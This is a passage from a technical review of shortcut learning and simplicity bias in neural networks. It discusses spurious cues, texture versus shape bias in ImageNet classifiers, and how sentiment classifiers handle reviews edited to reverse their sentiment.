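This is strong evidence for a narrow setting. The images were 32 pixels wide and the networks had two hidden layers, because the cost estimates require training many networks from scratch. The theory compares rules that use entirely separate cues, so it predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually and probably used some of each cue near the switching point. Marty and colleagues expect that ordinary data, which contains many interacting and partly predictive cues, may have no single dominant cue to switch from. Using the formula also requires knowing the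 cues in advance and being able to scramble them separately.

How much a learner must learn to use a rule depends on what it already knows. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data, leaves less to learn about complex cues once training on the task begins. The same reasoning may apply to people. Marty and colleagues remark that a person labelling the Waterbirds images might go by the bird alone. Someone who already knows what a duck looks like has little left to learn about that cue, so relying on the background instead would save them little effort. They did not test this on people, and people differ from these networks in many other ways.

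### Why networks need some preference for simplicity

Protection against unreliable complex cues is one example of how a preference for simplicity can help a network generalize. A large network can fit its training data with an enormous number of different functions, nearly all of which give wrong answers on new data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* that networks generalize largely because they strongly prefer the simple functions.

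Their main experiments used functions of seven binary inputs, the kind Valle Pérez and colleagues had studied. They trained a network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that agree with the training data, and picking one at random gives chance accuracy on the test inputs.

Valle Pérez and colleagues showed that networks favour simple functions, but not that this preference makes them generalize. To test that, Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the starting weights of tanh networks from a wider range, which makes complex functions more common. These networks also reached zero training error, but when the target function was simple, they did much worse on test inputs than networks started from the narrower range. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complex.

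Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to make the network favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. If random parameters produce each such function with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to start from any level of complexity. But if the probability falls only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions that are 100 bits more complex are, taken together, about 1,000 times as likely, so the network will usually fit the data with a function that is far too complex.

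Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Weakening the preference for simplicity increased test error. On MNIST, this increase was smaller when they corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, which made the target more complex.

These results explain why removing simplicity bias altogether would be a mistake. But the test data came from the same source as the training data, so the results don't show that the simplest cue is the right one when cues compete. Even a spurious cue can be useful on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a cue and its error on that data. Mingard and colleagues also note that too strong a preference for simplicity would make complex functions hard to find, though they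 couldn't strengthen it enough to test this.

### Where the usual preference is too strong

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which networks do better with a weaker preference for simple functions. They varied this preference by changing the activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input. An inner loop trained a network with a given curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then measured the trained network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

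For image classification, the learned curves were hardly better than ReLU. When the search began from ReLU, it ended with a curve very like GeLU, a smooth variant that many networks already use. But the learned curves helped considerably when the network had to output the class of the same images as a quantity (7.0 for a picture of a 7, say) instead of choosing among ten labels. The networks that did best on this version had learned more complex functions. So whether the usual bias helps depends on the form of the task as well as the data.

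Results on tables of data were mixed. Across 16 datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, which can change their answer abruptly when one input crosses a threshold. Networks with learned curves closed this gap, though complex functions worked best on some datasets and simple ones on others. Learned curves also helped with modular arithmetic, where networks that used them reached good test accuracy about ten times as fast.

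For images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, the ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. Teney and colleagues shifted the network towards the photographs by tuning its activation function on validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Shah and colleagues had found no such benefit from four standard activation functions. But with long enough training, even the network with the tuned function came to rely mainly on the digit.

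### Do larger networks need more exceptions?

A larger network can memorise more exceptions, so training might be less likely to move it off the simple cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this effect when they gave rare groups extra weight in training. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that every combination of label and spurious cue counted equally.

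On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. The largest networks scored below 40%, although they classified every training image correctly and had higher average test accuracy. On Waterbirds, the researchers varied the size of a classifier that used features from a fixed, pretrained network. A small classifier reached 73.4% on the worst group, while classifiers large enough to fit all the training data reached at most 57.6%.

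A small network can't memorise the exceptions, and errors on them add heavily to the loss because they are given extra weight, so it has to use a cue that works for them too. A large network can combine the spurious cue with memorised exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' linear model did in the previous section. Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large network does this when it requires the least memorisation, which is the case when exceptions are rare and the spurious cue is clearer than the core one.

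The experimenters checked this on synthetic data in which 10% of the examples were exceptions. Larger models did worse on the exceptions, but not after the experimenters replaced the spurious cue with noise. When they made exceptions as common as other examples, larger models did better than smaller ones.

For large models, discarding most of the ordinary examples worked much better than giving the exceptions more weight. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Discarding examples raises the share of exceptions without adding any, so performance must depend on more than the number of exceptions.

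None of this shows that size does harm under standard training, without extra weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested standard training more widely, on several kinds of image network and on the language model BERT. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but size made little difference on CelebA. Networks trained from scratch didn't improve with size.

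In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that larger pretrained models generally do better on the worst group, but only if the developer uses a suitable method to balance the classes. Showing the rarer class more often, or giving it more weight, eventually caused worst-group accuracy to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted to the few exceptions in that class after seeing them repeatedly. Discarding examples of the more common class avoided this on CelebA but made results worse on Waterbirds. Most Waterbirds images show landbirds, so cutting that class also removed many of the few images of landbirds on water.

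Recent models can still be less robust when they are larger. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194 models that relate images to text. In comparisons where only model size differed, larger models scored 2.6% higher on ImageNet on average but 4.2% lower in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a test with misleading backgrounds and objects. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness better than model size did.

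### Do early exceptions have a lasting effect?

A network that first learns from data in which the simple cue is unreliable might keep ignoring that cue later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying textures over CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten classes had its own texture, and the researchers varied how often an image carried the texture of its class. They then tested the networks on images whose texture belonged to a different class.

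After training with random textures, the networks classified 30.5% of these conflict images correctly and followed the texture on 6.8%. After training with textures that matched 75% of the time, they classified only 8.8% correctly and followed the texture on 74.7%. They mostly used the simple cue even though a quarter of the training images in that case were exceptions, far more than in the coloured digits. This is what we would expect from the compression account, because objects in photographs are much harder to recognise than digits.

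Park and colleagues then trained all the networks further on images in which texture reliably indicated the class. One pass through this data undid most of the early benefit. The networks that had started with random textures got 4.7% of the conflict images right and followed the texture on 82.7%. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture every time. Exceptions therefore have to stay in the data for as long as training continues.

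Lowering image quality did not have the same effect as including exceptions. When early training used degraded images whose texture always matched the label, the networks got none of the conflict images right, even before the further training. Texture still predicted every label, so the training did not require the networks to learn anything else.

Exceptions had more effect when the network could already recognise objects. In a separate test, Park and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on fixed features, most of them from pretrained networks. With random textures, it classified 56.9% of the conflict images correctly. Accuracy was 44.9% with textures that matched 75% of the time, but only 11.4% when they always matched. The classifier only had to give the existing features enough weight, rather than learn to detect objects, which may be why 25% exceptions were enough here. However,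 the textures were artificial, and ordinary photographs may not contain any texture that predicts the class so well.

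## Do image classifiers see texture instead of shape?

Texture bias is the best-known example of myopia in image classifiers, but the evidence for it is mixed. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture, while people classify it by shape. However, a standard network keeps most of its accuracy when experimenters smooth away texture in ordinary photographs, and loses far more when they break up local shape, such as the outline of an eye or a wheel. These networks rely on a narrow set of cues, but "texture" doesn't describe those cues well.

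### The cue-conflict experiment

Many researchers used to think that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they rely more on texture. The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur. For most man-made objects, the texture was a crowd of the same object, such as many bottles side by side.

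Four well-known networks classified all of these photographs correctly. The experimenters then used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture in the texture of another, to make 1,280 images. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. The shape-bias score, $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

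| | Answers that match the shape | Answers that match the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another ten people had instructions to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias.

To test whether the training data caused the networks' preference for texture, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained first on ordinary ImageNet and then on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to use shape. Without any retraining on ordinary photographs, the network still had the correct label among its five best guesses for 82.6% of them, a measure called top-5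 accuracy. A network trained only on ordinary photographs had a top-5 accuracy of just 16.4% on the stylised ones.

The paper explains the preference for texture as a form of simplicity bias. If textures are enough to classify ImageNet images, training does little to make a network learn anything else.

### How much of ImageNet can small patches solve?

Small patches are enough for most of ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that score each small patch of an image separately and average the scores. The score for class $c$ is

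$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot \phi(x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is one of $P$ patches, $\phi$ is a network that sees only that patch, and $w_c$ is a list of weights. A BagNet is the image counterpart of a bag-of-words model, since it is myopic by construction and can't use the arrangement of the patches. Five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

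A BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with patches 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the image's area, and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9%. The gap between the ResNet-50 and the 33-pixel BagNet was much larger when Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested both on Stylized-ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 scored 79.0% and the BagNet 48.9%.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNets, since the success of BagNets doesn't prove that they do. When they scrambled images to destroy the overall arrangement but keep the statistics of local features, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This test may be lenient, because the scrambling algorithm matches the hidden activations of a network. They also masked parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking well-separated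 parts together equals the sum of the separate effects. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it further, so they combine distant parts more.

Patches also contain more than texture. The BagNets relied mostly on the edges of objects and on details such as eyes and legs. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. Eyes and fingers have shapes that fit inside a 33-pixel patch, so BagNets are better evidence that *local* cues are enough for ImageNet than that texture is enough.

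### What makes a network follow texture?

Texture bias seems to depend more on how networks train on ImageNet than on their architecture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. One set contained Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to do so.

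"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" looked for the cause in data augmentation, the random changes made to training images. Standard training crops each image at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop may cut off most of a dog's outline but still show its fur, which makes shape the less reliable cue. Cropping to the centre instead raised the shape bias of all four networks tested (from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50).

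Other changes make texture less reliable. The experimenters added these step by step to the training of a ResNet-50:

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
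| Also with larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with stronger changes and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The training objective mattered less. SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But ordinary training with the same augmentations gave 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain SimCLR's result. Replacing convolution with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, made little difference.

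Hermann and colleagues also found that networks with a strong texture bias still encode shape. A linear decoder applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to decode in the final layers of both networks. Their texture bias is mostly the weak kind of myopia, as in the Waterbirds network.

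### Problems with the conflict test

A fair conflict test needs two clear cues of about equal strength, and many of the 1,280 images lack them. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. The textures also contain shapes. For example, an image with a "chair texture" can contain recognisable pieces of chairs.

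Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images. They got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People had recognised nearly all the texture photographs before style transfer, so the conversion seems to have made the textures unclear. This may partly explain people's strong shape bias. Burgert and colleagues note that the answer icons may have added to the bias because they showed the outlines of objects.

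Kim and colleagues' second criticism is that the shape-bias score is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture. For example, in an experiment by Hermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained to detect how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. Its answers matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%), but they matched the texture much less often (29.8% against 48.2%). The augmentation results are less affected by this problem, because the share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled.

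The last of their three criticisms is that the test restricts the answer options. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only 16 broad categories, so it can count an answer that wasn't the network's first choice. With the full set of labels, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the restricted scoring. Their first choice therefore usually matched neither the shape nor the texture. However, this criticism doesn't refute the claim of texture bias, because the ratio of texture to shape answers is even larger with the full set of labels.

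### Removing one cue at a time

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture point to the same label. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time with written category names instead of icons.

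The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
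| CLIP's image encoder | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

On this evidence, the basic ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape. Modern training, with longer schedules and stronger augmentation, greatly reduced this reliance, but not in every model. Two compact or efficient designs, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, kept only 22% and 24% of their performance without local shape.

CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions lead a model to rely more on meaning and less on low-level cues. They may be right, but DeiT did nearly as well without captions, and CLIP also trained on 400 million image-text pairs. We can't tell from this comparison how much the captions contributed.

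The two edits weren't equally strong, so the difference between 80% and 28% isn't decisive. By the paper's measurements, the filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Jiang and colleagues raised this same problem with comparing losses across cues. A filter that removed most of the texture might have reduced the network's performance much more, although it would also have damaged shape.

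The choice of photographs also made texture look less important. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and telling a dog from a truck requires less detail than telling two breeds of dog apart. When the experimenters repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its performance without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

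Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. To measure their effect, the experimenters copied the edges from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8-by-8 grid, the added edges alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, while real shuffling reduced it to 7%. The false edges explain a good part of the loss, but not all of it. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge such artefacts and add that modern training may have prepared networks for them. For example, a common augmentation called Cutout blanks out part of each image, which somewhat resembles shuffling.

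Their paper's title says that ImageNet-trained networks "are not biased towards texture", and the paper argues specifically against an *inherent* bias. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data, so there is little dispute on that point. The two papers disagree instead about which cues ImageNet-trained networks use. Their results are compatible if texture overrides shape when it covers the whole picture and the two cues conflict, but contributes less when they agree.

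### Testing each cue separately

Kim and colleagues instead showed networks one cue at a time. Their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 source photographs in 20 classes. People can recognise ten of the classes by shape (such as hourglasses) and ten by texture (such as strawberries and cheetahs). The researchers made shape images by drawing an object's contours in white on black, and texture images by cutting patches from inside the object and rearranging them. Raters agreed on these images much more often than on the cue-conflict images, with scores of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

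The researchers score each cue by where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all its labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$. A network that always ranks the correct label first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5.

A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so it showed no preference. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture. Its low shape score supports the test, because a network that sees only tiny patches should do badly on outlines. The ResNet-50's much higher shape score also means that it was not relying on small patches alone. Modern training recipes raised that score to as much as 0.85, and most of them raised the texture score too. CLIP-style models and DINOv2, which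 learns from unlabelled images, both showed a preference for shape.

Adversarial training gives very different results on the two tests. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the standard network. On REFINED-BIAS, however, its shape sensitivity was only 0.43 and its texture sensitivity 0.50, both lower than the standard network's. Kim and colleagues take this as a failure of the conflict test. It could also mean that the network classifies by shape when cues conflict but has trouble with the white-on-black outlines in REFINED-BIAS, which look nothing like its training images. Geirhos and colleagues had used style transfer because networks had this difficulty with drawings. REFINED-BIAS reduces the difficulty, but the top prediction of convolutional networks is still correct for only 46% of its shape images.

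The choice of classes also affects the result. When the researchers repeated the analysis with classes that had no distinctive shape or texture, most of the expected differences between training methods disappeared. The balance between 0.56 and 0.57 for the ResNet-50 on these 20 classes may therefore not hold for the rest of ImageNet.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the removal test of Burgert and colleagues for using ratios and for not fully accounting for low-level texture. They compared it with REFINED-BIAS on networks whose training should increase their preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS showed the expected increase for all four types of training, but the removal test didn't show it consistently. For networks trained with shape augmentation, the removal test indicated a preference for texture or no preference for shape.

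This comparison is weaker evidence against the removal test than it appears. The removal test measures the drop in performance separately for each cue, so the objection to a ratio between shape and texture doesn't apply to its main results. It also measures how much a network relies on a cue, while REFINED-BIAS measures how well the network recognises it. A network that learns to recognise shapes in many forms may lose less performance when the test disrupts them, and so score as less reliant on shape. The comparison also depends on its designers being right about the effect each kind of training should have.

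### Local shape can still be a narrow cue

The claim that a classifier is myopic concerns both the kind of cue it uses and how much of the image it uses at once. Describing the cue as "texture" specifies its kind and suggests that the classifier relies on small regions of the image. If the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, "texture" is the wrong word, but the network may still be limited to small regions.

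The images are 224 pixels wide, so tiles from a 3-by-3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and tiles from a 6-by-6 grid about 37. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the larger tiles were shuffled and 28% when the smaller ones were. It apparently relied much more on intact structures a few dozen pixels across, such as a head or a wheel, than on their arrangement.

However, people kept 97% of their accuracy when the larger tiles were shuffled, even though they can see whole shapes. A dog, for example, is easy to recognise from its head alone. The network's loss of accuracy with the smaller tiles is better evidence of myopia. Those tiles still contained the original colours and textures, and people used what was left to keep 76% of their accuracy. The network depended on one kind of cue and couldn't compensate when that cue was lost.

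Testing whether a network can use global shape requires images that differ only in that. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides pairs of generated images that look like objects from two different categories, out of nine in total. Both images in a pair are made of the same patches in different arrangements, so a BagNet-style count of the patches can't tell them apart.

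Transformers trained on unlabelled images or on captions, such as DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, did best. Networks trained on ordinary labels scored lower, even when they were about as accurate on standard tests. The best models had learned to combine evidence from across the image, and their performance collapsed when the experimenters stopped distant patches from exchanging information, especially in the middle layers.

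### When fine texture is the better cue

In some fields, classifiers should use texture. A pathologist looks at the fine structure of tissue, and the outline of the sample means very little. If networks had a fixed preference for texture, they should do well on such images.

Burgert and colleagues found that the features a network relies on vary with the type of image. Networks trained on satellite images relied on texture much more than networks trained on everyday photographs did. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, except for those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. The pattern also varied considerably between medical datasets.

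But networks can also underuse texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images including tissue, fabric and ground surfaces. They split each image into wave patterns, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that vary quickly. (This image frequency is different from the function frequency in spectral bias.) The coarse patterns carry features such as shading and camera effects, and the fine ones carry most of the texture.

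The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the full images and then removed one component at a time from the test images. A few of the coarsest components accounted for most of the network's accuracy. Removing the coarsest one lowered accuracy by 28% on images of ground surfaces and by 24% on images of tissue. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of everyday objects, the drops were spread more evenly across components.

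They then trained new networks on images without the coarsest components, and accuracy rose by up to 10% over networks trained on the full images. On tissue images it went from 84% to 88%. This resembles the slab experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which networks followed a simple cue although a complex one predicted better. Here, however, the images were real and the test data ordinary, which partly answers the reviewer who objected that anyone can construct a dataset on which a preference for simplicity does harm.

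Availability may explain much of the result. Coarse components make up most of the variation in an image. After removing them, the researchers rescaled the inputs, which would have magnified the remaining fine components. The original network may have neglected the fine components because they were faint rather than because they required a more complex function.

Reliance on coarse components also made the networks fragile. Simulated fog, which mainly changes these components, reduced accuracy by as much as 70%, and training without them recovered up to 40%. Under blur, which mainly damages fine detail, the same training method sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

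Results differed for large pretrained models, which the researchers froze before training a linear classifier on their features. On ground surfaces, removing coarse (low-frequency) components raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5%. DINOv3, a much larger model, stayed about the same at first, and CLIP got sharply worse. Şirin and colleagues conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards coarse components. But their definition of a low-frequency shortcut requires accuracy to improve when those components are removed, and CLIP's fell. CLIP's frozen encoder had also never trained on images altered this way, so their unfamiliar appearance may explain part of the drop.

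Another version of CLIP's encoder came close to human results when Burgert and colleagues removed shape and texture from everyday photographs. Good results on objects such as cats and trucks may therefore not carry over to surfaces such as gravel and grass.

Şirin and colleagues present the removal of coarse components as a diagnostic tool and don't claim it is the best remedy. On images of galaxies and land cover, where shape also matters, removing them lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% but improved accuracy on corrupted images by up to 3% for galaxies and 7% for land cover.

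### Does shape bias predict robustness?

Shape bias is a poor predictor of robustness in general. The idea that it should help comes from the original paper, whose title includes the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". In that paper's main experiments, the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet beat the standard one on almost every distortion, but not on blur. On a broader benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, however, it did slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50, with an error score of 77.3 against 76.7 (lower is better). A network trained on both stylised and ordinary images scored 69.3.

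The network with by far the strongest shape bias was therefore no more robust on this benchmark than the standard one. The network trained on both kinds of image did best, though Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias at only 37%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained that network further on ordinary photographs. It became slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network, and an object detector built on it scored 75.1, against 70.7 for one built on the standard network. Yet Kim and colleagues measured its shape bias at 23%, almost the same as the standard network's 22%. The stylised images seem to have helped in some way that the shape-bias score doesn't capture. This fits earlier work by Mummadi and colleagues, which Burgert and colleagues cite as finding that stylisation may improve robustness independently of shape bias.

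The augmentation experiments by Hermann and colleagues support the same conclusion. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.9% while shape bias rose from 19.5% to 48.7%. Further training raised shape bias to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches stayed at about 30%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs kept falling.

The benefit of a stronger shape bias also depends on how the images change. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with different augmentations. Those with a stronger shape bias usually coped better with changes in style but worse with noise, and the paper advises against increasing shape bias to make networks more robust. In one exception, training on stylised images made a ResNet-50 more robust to noise.

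*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, which was the only regular pattern among the networks it examined. The networks most resistant to adversarial changes were adversarially trained and had a shape bias of around 0.5, so neither shape nor texture dominated.

Networks with a higher shape bias can be more or less accurate on ordinary images depending on which networks are compared, so the shape-bias score alone can't support a general rule. Kim and colleagues found that among networks with the same architecture but different training, those with a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images were less accurate on ImageNet. Among networks with the same training but different architectures, the more shape-biased ones were more accurate.

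Their separate sensitivity scores gave a more consistent result when only the training varied. Networks that recognised both cues better were also more accurate. This suggests that developers should want networks to learn shape in addition to texture rather than in place of it. But the correlation is with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, not with robustness.

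## Do sentiment classifiers read sentences or count words?

Simple sentiment classifiers depend heavily on individual words, including some that express no opinion. Classifiers built on pretrained language models such as BERT depend less on such words, but early ones still got many negated sentences wrong. The best-known evidence comes from film reviews that people edited to reverse their sentiment, and it mainly shows that classifiers give weight to the wrong words. Tests of negation and word order better show whether classifiers take account of how words combine.

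### What a sum of word scores can't do

The simplest sentiment classifier gives each word a score, adds up the scores of the words in a text, adds a constant, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. Suppose it has to label "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. If $w$ stands for a word's score and $b$ for the constant, the positive labels require

$$w_{\text{good}} + b > 0, \qquad w_{\text{not}} + w_{\text{bad}} + b > 0$$

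and the negative labels require

$$w_{\text{bad}} + b < 0, \qquad w_{\text{not}} + w_{\text{good}} + b < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_{\text{good}} + w_{\text{bad}} + w_{\text{not}} + 2b > 0$. Adding the other two shows that the same sum must be less than zero, so no choice of scores works. "Not" would have to lower the total next to "good" and raise it next to "bad", but in a sum it adds the same amount each time.

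A more flexible bag-of-words model could handle these four phrases by treating "not" and "bad" as a combination. But no bag-of-words model can distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", because they contain the same words.

These limits reduce accuracy surprisingly little on real reviews. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the words in 19,000 film reviews. It labelled 87.8% of new reviews correctly. A Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words in order, forwards and backwards, got 86.3% after training on the same reviews, so word order gave it no advantage. BERT, which had already trained on a large body of text, got 93.2%. A long review usually contains several opinion words, so misreading one negated phrase rarely changes the label.

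### Reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

A classifier can get most reviews right by using words that merely tend to accompany praise or criticism. To test for this, Kaushik and colleagues took about 2,400 reviews from the film site IMDb, half of them positive. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of each review while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. Some editors replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing" or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others made praise sarcastic by putting words like "realistic" in quotation marks.

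The experimenters trained classifiers on different mixtures of original and edited reviews, then tested them on 488 other reviews and the edited versions of those. Each cell gives accuracy on the originals, then on the edited versions:

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
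| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 87.8% / 76.2% | 88.7% / 79.5% | 93.2% / 93.9% |

The SVM was not guessing, although its 51.0% on edited reviews is close to chance. If it had ignored the edits, it would have given both versions of each review the same label and scored only 20% on the edited ones. To reach 51.0%, it must have labelled both versions correctly for at least 31% of the reviews. By the same reasoning, BERT got both versions right for at least 70%.

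The SVM's word scores help explain its errors. Words that counted strongly towards a positive label included "romantic", "lives" and "has", while "horror", "script", "minutes" and "jesus" counted towards a negative one. None of these words expresses an opinion, so the editors usually left them in place. A negative review of a horror film still contained "horror" after an editor had made it positive. These associations are therefore reversed in the edited reviews, which may also explain why classifiers trained only on those reviews did badly on the originals.

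When the training data included both versions of each review, "horror" appeared about equally often with each label and stopped being a useful cue. Adding 1,700 edited reviews to the 1,700 originals raised the SVM's accuracy on edited reviews to 87.3%, while adding 1,700 ordinary reviews raised it only to 54.3%. On original reviews, the SVM was slightly less accurate with the added edited reviews (83.7%) than with the added ordinary ones (85.1%).

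### Is this evidence of word counting?

The SVM trained on both versions still only added up word scores, yet it classified 87.3% of the edited reviews correctly. Most of its earlier errors must have come from wrong word scores rather than from ignoring how words combine. Some edits, such as the sarcastic ones, depend on more than single words, but the accuracies aren't broken down by type of edit, so they don't show how well the classifiers handled sarcasm.

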